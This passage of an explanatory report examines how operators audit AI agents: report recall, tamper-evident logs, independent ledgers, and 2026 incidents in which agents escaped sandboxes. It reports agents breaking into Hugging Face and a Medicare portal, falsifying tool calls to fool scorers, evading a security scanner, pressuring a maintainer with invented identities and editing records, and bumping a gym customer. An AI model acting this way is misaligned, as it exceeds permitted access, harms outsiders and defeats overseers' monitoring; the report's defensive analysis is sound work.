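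A clean report is less likely to be correct when the work is harder. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, even the best agent failed about half of its library upgrades. If 500 of the 1,000 tasks had a problem and recall stayed at 60%, the agent would report 300 problems and miss 200. If it still raised a false alarm on about one sound task in 60, 29% of its 692 clean reports would be wrong. But precision would rise to 97%, so anyone who investigated only the reported problems would think the reports had improved.

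If the agent never reports a problem, as in the 160 browser runs, recall is zero, and the chance of a problem is the same after the developer reads a clean report as before.

Operators can measure precision easily because they investigate reported problems anyway. To estimate recall, they also have to check a random sample of the clean reports. In the first example, checking 100 of the 925 would reveal about four hidden problems. With so few, the true number across all 925 could plausibly be between about 15 and 90, so recall could be between about 40% and 80%. A larger sample would narrow the range but take people more time to check.

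### What makes a report auditable

Checking a clean report requires evidence from outside the report. The auditor has to compare the report with a record of actions that the agent can't edit and with a success condition set before the work began.

If an agent can edit the record of its actions, that record may be as unreliable as the agent's own report. In some of the 8,600 coding sessions, agents wrote execution log entries that their instructions reserved for independent agents. An agent that can also choose its own standard of success may choose one that its work happens to meet.

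For the glob upgrade, the success condition might be that the project uses version 10.3.3, no code calls the old function name, and every original test runs and passes. The operator would keep a copy of those tests where the agent can't change them, and separate software would run them after the agent stops. If the agent had disabled a test in the repository, the software would still run it from the protected copy. The software could then compare the outcome with the agent's claim that all tests pass. Some upgrades legitimately require changes to the tests. The condition would then fail, and a person would have to decide whether the changes were justified.

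A success condition can also be too narrow, as the 222 tests of the web table were. To find out whether the agents' libraries did anything, Ma and colleagues disabled functions in them and ran the tests again. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, which showed that the tests had never used the library. In another run, the page did use the library, and 12 of the 29 tests failed. An operator could use the same technique to check whether a set of tests covers the work the agent was asked to deliver.

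Hiding the success condition makes it harder for an agent to build only what the condition measures. But agents that could see the test results reproduced far more of the table's behaviour. An operator could share some of the tests and hold back the rest, so the agent gets useful feedback without knowing everything the final check covers.

### Five requirements for an audit

*Auditable Agents* sets out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each of its five requirements answers a different question:

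| Requirement | Question | Example from the glob upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each command appears with its arguments and output |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The record includes a blocked push, the second attempt and the approval in between |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Approvals appear in a form that software can compare with the rule on merging |
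| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The push leads back to the agent, any helper agent and the developer who assigned the job |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Nobody can change an entry without leaving evidence |

An auditor who applies a rule to the record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, if the record omits approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a merge was authorised, however many other events it contains. The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires judgement.

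The framework grades a record's integrity on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change the record unnoticed. At level 1, the system only allows new entries to be added. At level 2, each entry includes a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the previous entry, so an entry that is later changed no longer matches its stored hash. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

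The researchers argue that an operator has to work on auditability before, during and after deployment, and they offer measurements for each stage:

- **Before deployment**, a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses, not direct evidence of poor records, but a system with unchecked inputs is less likely to keep a trustworthy record.
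- **During a run**, a program called Aegis checked each tool call before it took effect and wrote a signed record of it. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond.
- **After a run**, the researchers tried to reconstruct which agent had written which part of a joint text when the logs were missing. They relied on a statistical pattern hidden in each agent's output and attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test without any agent identifiers, they identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time, though other methods managed 4% at most.

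The same researchers developed all three tools, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited any system. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks, but this result is also uncertain, since a program that missed 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. The evidence that protected records add little delay is stronger than the evidence that an auditor could use them to settle a real dispute.

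### Who writes the record

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody changed a log entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them the harness alone writes the record. They compare such a record to hearsay in court, because it is the harness's account of its own actions.

In a test of the protection that hashes provide, one harness was made to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records as intact.

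Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of the records from one set of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, although each record looked complete.

Readers often miss tampering even when they are asked to look for it. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. Two of the models each noticed 49% of the alterations, but wrongly suspected 5% and 20% of the untouched records. A third noticed 85% but suspected 42% of the untouched records. People judging by majority in groups of three noticed 37%. The models could usually identify from a record what fault an agent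 had been working on, in up to 91% of runs, so an unverified record is still useful for finding out what went wrong when nobody doubts the harness.

As described earlier, Zhao proposed comparing an agent's log with a record kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through. Dai and colleagues built a system of this kind. A separate process keeps a ledger of everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs started and the files changed. Software then compares this ledger with the harness's record. Entries missing from the record are omissions, and entries that appear only in the record were invented or changed.

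The researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before they collected a new set of runs. On those runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from a single harmless difference, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers added more exceptions. An operator who adopted the method would probably have to make similar adjustments for each new format.

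In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger of messages contained the false result too. An agent in this position would report the false result in good faith. The log of programs still held the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as the operator who keeps it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for protecting the agent's logs, but that organisation may have a reason to alter them in a dispute with a customer. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger. Not every provider keeps such copies, and the copies don't show what the agent did on the machine. The tasks in the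 tests also lasted at most seven minutes.

Work on standards has started with the harness's own record. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an Internet Engineering Task Force draft for hash-chained agent records that match the logging requirements of the EU's AI Act. The draft assumes a single writer, so a record could meet the standard and still be false from the start.

### When isolation hides the agent

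Many companies already have an independent record of what happens on their employees' computers. Their security teams install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs running on each machine and raises an alarm if one behaves suspiciously. If an agent opened a credentials file and contacted an unknown server, this software might detect it even if the agent's report mentioned neither action.

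Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork's code prevented security software from monitoring that code. The software detects only the process that runs the virtual machine and can't inspect the programs inside it. Business customers asked Anthropic why, and some have to monitor every machine to meet compliance obligations.

Anthropic's answer so far is to let administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's events afterward, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. If an administrator retrieved the logs hours after an agent uploaded a confidential file, the company could cancel any exposed credentials, but it would be too late to stop the upload. The logs also come from the product that ran the agent, so they don't replace the independent record that the security software would have kept. The company could compare them with its own network logs, though encryption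 may limit those to the addresses contacted and the amount of data sent.

Anthropic gave up some isolation when it moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Claude Code's sandbox separates the agent from the developer's machine less completely than a virtual machine does, but its commands run as ordinary processes on that machine, where security software should be able to monitor them.

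Isolation can also make an agent easier to observe. In the test with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy, so the harness couldn't contact the model without leaving an entry in the ledger. A company could ask for a similar recorder at the edge of Cowork's virtual machine, one that the company controls and that reports events as they happen. It would log what crossed the boundary but not which programs ran inside. A recorder inside the virtual machine would log those too, but code that gained full control of the virtual machine could switch it off.

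## Whether barriers hold, and what reveals a breach

A recorder at the edge of a sandbox is useful only if someone reviews its records in time to act. In 2026, agents got past or around their limits in several incidents that affected outsiders, and their operators often found out late.

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model posts its work publicly | OpenAI gives no date | OpenAI gives no date | Unknown, though OpenAI says it closed the post quickly |
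| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July, and linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 8–9 days |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Agents tested by AISI target real people and organisations | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | About 3 months |

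All five happened during evaluations, some with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often agents break out in ordinary use.

### A public pull request

OpenAI's long-running model, which the company temporarily withdrew from internal use, was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark. Participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox should have blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and opened the pull request.

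Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI attributes the difference to the new model's persistence. The sandbox's success with earlier models was therefore poor evidence that it would hold against one that kept trying for an hour.

The pull request was public, but OpenAI doesn't explain how its staff noticed it or whether the model told its user. OpenAI closed it quickly, yet other participants had already seen the method and used it in their submissions. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was only a better way to train a small model, so its release did little harm.

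In a separate case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it changed its approach and openly told its user that the purpose was to avoid the scanner. The disclosure was honest, but it could have prevented the next step only if someone had read it in time or the harness had paused the session.

### The breach of Hugging Face

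In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to get out. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private data and source code.

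Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board inside the package service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

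Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had found a way to get the required answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject the result. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer did not check transcripts, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

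The sandbox was sound in some respects and misconfigured in others. Its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and nobody had known about the flaws in the package service. But OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for that service. On 19 July, agents also took control of an underlying machine through an already public weakness.

Agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, and OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

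The agents' reasoning was often candid, but the alarm did not come from their own reports. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company, arguably without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Some agents also tampered with the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes.

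The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false entries, so an auditor who relied on them alone would have had a partly corrupted record. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but that statement may refer to different logs or earlier runs.

### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation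 didn't need to stop. When the service crashed a week later, the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials inside its research environment. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the threat had been over for some time by then and the FBI knew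 about it.

OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents reasoned so openly. But OpenAI judged this after the breach, when it already knew which signs mattered. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the evaluation, and in June they let it continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

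OpenAI had already been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it had watched research evaluations less closely. On 20 July, it said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to the long-running model. That statement applied to that deployment, not to tests such as ExploitGym.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The barrier may also belong to someone other than the agent's operator. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines and tried to get figures from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent found a way around the blocks and accessed files that weren't public.

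OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent apparently wrote files to an internal server.

The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The published details don't show how strong its controls were, or whether the agent mentioned the workaround in its answer. A sealed sandbox would have prevented the breach, but an agent can't do internet research inside one. An allowlist might not have prevented it, because the portal was a reasonable source to approve. As in the Claude Cowork leak, access to an address let the agent do more there than anyone had intended.

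The Australian government's systems didn't detect the breach. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. OpenAI had known for 30 of those days, a delay that faster detection would not have shortened.

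Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notification and said investigators would also examine why the government had missed the breach. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation.

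### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and hadn't specifically forbidden them to act against outsiders. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

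In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

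The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left instructions and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

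AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system that monitored the evaluation as it ran.

The software project itself required a person to approve changes, and that rule stopped the malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve it despite pressure from the agent. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

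### Misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a barrier that its staff wrongly thought was in place. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the agents did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected, and Claude didn't need to find a flaw in a sandbox to reach their systems.

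The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but continued the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry's automatic checks removed it. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison between models.

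The models' reasoning about whether their targets were real had been in Anthropic's transcripts, in some cases for months, when anyone first looked for it. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it had managed to reach had detected the activity.

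### Better sandboxes or better detection

These incidents may have happened because the operators built or configured their sandboxes badly, in which case the remedy is better sandboxes. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own case, calling it "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Checking the network connections before the tests would probably have prevented the breaches. The AISI incident also supports this explanation, because AISI had left the internet open in that evaluation while using fine-grained network controls in its others. It now plans to add such controls to its hacking tests.

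But a configuration error doesn't fully explain what the models did. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company, and the AISI agent deceived people when it could have worked only on the simulated network. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than its model, although it acknowledges that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and says it will train the model to behave better.

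The other reading is that persistent agents will eventually find a gap in almost any sandbox, so operators should put more effort into detecting and disclosing breaches. The public pull request is good evidence, because the new model escaped from a sandbox that had contained earlier models. The Hugging Face incident also supports this reading, since agents found another way out soon after OpenAI had closed the first.

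Running many agents at once makes it more likely that one will find a gap. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. The agents attacking Hugging Face could share discoveries on their message board, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

But detection performed badly too. In the four incidents with known dates, the operator noticed only after agents had acted against outsiders. OpenAI's staff also received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluations continue. Detection prevents harm only if it is fast enough to stop the agent and the people who receive an alert have the authority and willingness to end the run. Disclosure to the people affected can limit further damage, as can an agent's own report, but neither can undo a leak.

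Barriers can also make detection easier. The unusual traffic that alerted AISI came from an agent trying to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent without those restrictions might have produced only ordinary-looking traffic.

The best remedy also depends on whether the operator can remove a route entirely. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from the research environment where the incident happened, which prevented future attacks through that service, including any that relied on undiscovered flaws. A developer who wants an agent to do the glob upgrade can't do the same, because the agent has to download packages. That developer can limit the connection and keep valuable credentials out of reach, but would still need a way to notice misuse.

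OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. These controls have to be independent in practice. OpenAI kept its agents in separate sandboxes, but they could all reach the same package service, which they could use to communicate with each other and to get out of the sandboxes.

### Evaluations and ordinary use

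The Hugging Face, AISI and Anthropic incidents happened while agents were trying to hack something, under conditions that most users will never create. The developers had switched off filters that would normally block such work, and OpenAI gave some of its agents far more time to reason than its products allow. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using Codex's normal harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both are companies' claims about their own products, but AISI also found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

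Agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for public spending figures, and the model that opened the pull request was trying to train a small language model efficiently. In May, another OpenAI agent was supposed to complete a spreadsheet during training but couldn't open the linked files without internet access. It tried to get access by attacking the package service, but failed. These are all tasks a customer might assign, although none of these agents was working for one.

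There is little basis for estimating how common such incidents are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or falsified results. Calculating a rate from that count would require knowing how many sessions the agents ran, and the count leaves out undetected incidents. Anthropic discovered its three only by searching old transcripts.

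METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Its work with Redwood on the Hugging Face attack did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI's staff responded, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. So the evidence on why the barriers failed and why staff took so long to react comes largely from OpenAI. Anthropic and AISI have said they also intend to have METR review their incidents.

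## When a report is worth more than a barrier

Nobody can yet say how often agents break out in ordinary use, but operators still have to decide how much access to give them. A simple formula shows which facts matter most to that decision. It compares the value of the work an agent completes with the harm it causes, after allowing for harm that somebody notices and undoes:

net value per task = qV − pL(1 − dr)

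- q is the chance that the agent completes the task.
- V is the value of the completed task.
- p is the chance that the agent causes harm.
- L is the cost of that harm.
- d is the chance that somebody notices the harm in time to act.
- r is the share of the cost that they can then undo.

A barrier lowers p and often q, while a report raises d. Neither can change r much, because r depends on the kind of action and on preparations such as backups.

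### The library upgrade in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the glob upgrade is worth $200 to the company and a harmful run costs $5,000. Under the tight setting, the agent can contact only the package registry. The agent completes 60% of upgrades and causes harm in 0.2% of runs. The looser setting also lets it contact the test database and the open web, which raises the completion rate to 85% and the rate of harm to 2%. Both settings use the same reporting, and somebody notices 90% of the harm in time.

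| Average per task | Tight setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value of completed work | $120 | $170 |
| Harm before anyone undoes it | $10 | $100 |
| Harm left if r = 0.95 | $1.45 | $14.50 |
| Net value if r = 0.95 | $118.55 | $155.50 |
| Net value if r = 0 | $110 | $70 |

The looser setting yields $50 more in completed work than the tight one. If people can undo 95% of the harm they notice, harm costs about $13 more under the looser setting, which leaves it about $37 ahead. If they can't undo any, harm costs $90 more, and the tight setting comes out $40 ahead.

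Without reports, the looser setting would be worth $70 whatever the value of r. Switching to the tight setting would raise that to $110. Keeping the looser setting and adding reports would raise it to $155.50 if r is 0.95, which makes reports worth more than the barrier, but wouldn't raise it at all if r is 0.

The break-even point is where the extra work equals the extra harm:

(0.85 − 0.60) × $200 = (0.02 − 0.002) × $5,000 × (1 − 0.9r)

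This simplifies to 50 = 90(1 − 0.9r), so r is about 0.49. The looser setting is better if people can undo more than about half of the harm they notice. If it also needs $10 of review per task, its gain falls to $40 and the break-even value of r rises to about 0.62.

The cost of harm matters as much as r. If a harmful run cost less than about $2,800, the looser setting would be better even if nobody could undo the harm. At $50,000, the tight setting would be better even if people could undo all the harm they noticed, because they would still miss one case in ten.

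The result also depends on the large 25-point gap in completion. CaMeL reduced Qwen3-max's completion rate by about that much in tests by Li and colleagues, but their own defence reduced it by only two points. With a two-point gap, the looser setting would gain $4 of work and lose $13 to harm, even with r at 0.95. An operator who can build a tight sandbox that rarely stops the agent from completing its tasks has little reason to loosen it.

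### When the agent and its report fail together

The formula treats the chance of harm and the chance of noticing it as separate, but one cause can affect both. A tampered README that tricks the agent into sending out a file can also make the agent's report look normal, and an agent that disables a test to appear successful has the same reason to leave that out of its report.

Suppose hijacked agents cause half of the harm in the glob upgrade and nobody notices that half in time. The average d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and with r at 0.95 the tight setting is better by about $1.50. The agent still reports its honest mistakes as reliably as before. An operator who estimates d from known incidents would miss this change, because unnoticed incidents aren't in the count.

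The looser setting may also have a lower d than the tight one, since an agent with more access has more ways to alter the evidence. If d stays at 0.9 in the tight setting, the looser one needs a d of at least 0.51 to be the better choice.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, describes several hypothetical failures of this kind. In one, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on the company's machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so a single request causes damage and destroys some of the evidence. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any log deletion before it happens.

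Protecting the log doesn't always help. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log correctly shows that a trusted agent approved the payments, which makes them look legitimate and delays detection. To notice the fraud, the company would need evidence that didn't pass through the agent, such as confirmation from the department that supposedly ordered the goods. The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, as well as alerts for when an agent's behaviour doesn't match its stated intentions.

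### Rare, large losses

An average cost of $5,000 can hide a few much larger losses. Suppose one harmful run in 200 leaks customer data, costs the company $1 million and can't be undone. In the looser setting, this would happen once in 10,000 upgrades and add $100 to the average cost of each. If the tight setting still made harm ten times rarer, these leaks would add only $10. Even with r at 0.95 for all other harm, the tight setting would now be about $53 cheaper per upgrade.

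The company would probably conclude the opposite from its own experience. A team doing 1,000 upgrades a year in the looser setting would have about a 90% chance of avoiding such a leak that year. Its records would then show more finished upgrades, some minor damage that people mostly repaired, and no sign that the setting was a bad choice.

Comparing averages also works only if the operator can survive a bad year. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a company, it can't make up for that loss with the gains from later upgrades, so it has reason to choose the tight setting even when the looser one is slightly better by the formula.

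### When someone else pays

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book him into a gym class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he was using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with Anthropic's Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed another customer from the list and told him it had done so. When he asked it to undo this, it said it couldn't put the person back.

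The agent reported the harm promptly and accurately, but by then it could not undo any of it. In the formula, d was 1 and r was 0, so the report recovered nothing. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* adds that the published account gives no sign that anyone told the customer who lost the place. Gym staff might have been able to restore the booking if they had known, so r can depend on whether the report reaches the right person as well as on the software.

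Andrew lost nothing. Operators in his position who count only their own losses will choose settings that are too loose. Suppose outsiders bear 80% of the $5,000 cost in the glob upgrade and nobody can undo any of it. The company would count only $1,000 and find the looser setting $32 better, but counting everyone's losses makes the tighter setting $40 better.

Liability could correct this by making operators pay for harm to others, but it is unclear who would be liable. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists the user, OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model and the gym as candidates, and reports little settled law on which of them would be responsible. In response to the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent may deal with third-party services or other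 users.

### Loosening only what people can undo

A single value of r for a whole job is misleading, because most jobs mix reversible and irreversible actions. In the glob upgrade, a bad edit is easy to reverse before the merge, but a leaked key is not. The operator can therefore loosen the limits on edits while keeping tight limits on actions that could leak a key.

Suppose half of the harmful runs are leaks, which nobody can undo, and r is 0.95 for the rest. With d at 0.9, the tight setting is worth about $114 per task and the looser one about $113. A selective setting that prevents leaks as well as the tight one but otherwise leaves the agent free would be worth about $148 if it completed 80% of upgrades. It would beat both of the others as long as it completed at least 64%.

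The right combination differs from one kind of work to another:

| Work | Barrier | Report | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research | Broad access to public pages; no private data, credentials or permission to submit anything | Sources used, pages it couldn't open, and any blocks it met | An answer that gives a source for each main claim |
| Repository work | One project folder, approved downloads, and a token that can only push a new branch and open a pull request | Skipped tests, unchecked assumptions and unfinished parts | A pull request that a colleague must approve |
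| Email assistant | One person's mailbox; permission to save drafts but not to send them | Messages it relied on, and any instructions it found in them | A draft that shows recipients and attachments |
| Production systems | Read access by default; short-lived credentials for approved changes; no ability to alter logs or backups | What it changed, what happened next, and what it couldn't confirm | A plan that lists each change and how to reverse it |

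**Read-only research.** A narrow allowlist lowers q considerably here, because nobody knows in advance which sites will have the answer. Broad access is reasonable if the agent holds nothing worth stealing and can't change anything. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed that the operator has to enforce the second condition. For example, a proxy can refuse requests that submit data and stop the agent when a site denies it access. If the research uses confidential files, the operator should allow access to those files and block the agent's connection to the outside.

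The main remaining harm is that somebody acts on a wrong answer. The reader can use the sources to check the important claims before acting, so the answer doesn't need a separate approval step.

Reports are worth most in repository work, because a developer can still correct nearly everything in the pull request before the merge. If the agent discloses an unchecked assumption, the reviewer can often test it in a few minutes. A leak can't be corrected this way, so the agent shouldn't be able to read private keys or customer records, however good its reports are.

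An email assistant should normally have to stop at a draft, because nobody can take back a sent message. It also needs access to only one mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate cites an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions.

Requiring approval for every message would go too far. Suppose a wrong meeting confirmation costs $20 and the assistant sends one in every 100 messages. Without review, these mistakes cost an average of 20 cents per message. Thirty seconds of review by an employee who costs $60 an hour costs 50 cents, more than it could save. An operator could let the assistant send confirmations in a fixed format to people already invited to the meeting, and keep everything else as drafts.

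**Production systems.** Mistakes in live systems can be very expensive, but so can delays. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, the head of Coralogix, describes a rule requiring human approval for every action that touches production. He says it was safe but made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't investigate without waiting for approval. He prefers to let agents run approved read-only queries automatically, check reversible changes more strictly, and require a person's approval for irreversible or far-reaching ones. Coralogix sells monitoring software and Assaraf gives no figures, but the formula supports sorting actions this way. Approval is worth the delay when L is large and r is small, and reading diagnostic data rarely meets either condition.

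However, those categories can be wrong. An agent can restore the old settings after a bad change to a payment system, but that won't recover the orders customers abandoned in the meantime. A read-only query can return customer records, which an agent with an open connection could then leak. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises cyber defenders to estimate how risky each action by an agent would be and automate the least risky first, which often means having the agent advise a person instead of changing a system. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said in September 2026 that researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk.

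### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic chooses its barriers partly by how well the user can oversee the agent, and it advises developers to match the strength of isolation to that ability. It warns against both too much friction for experts and too much trust in everyone else.

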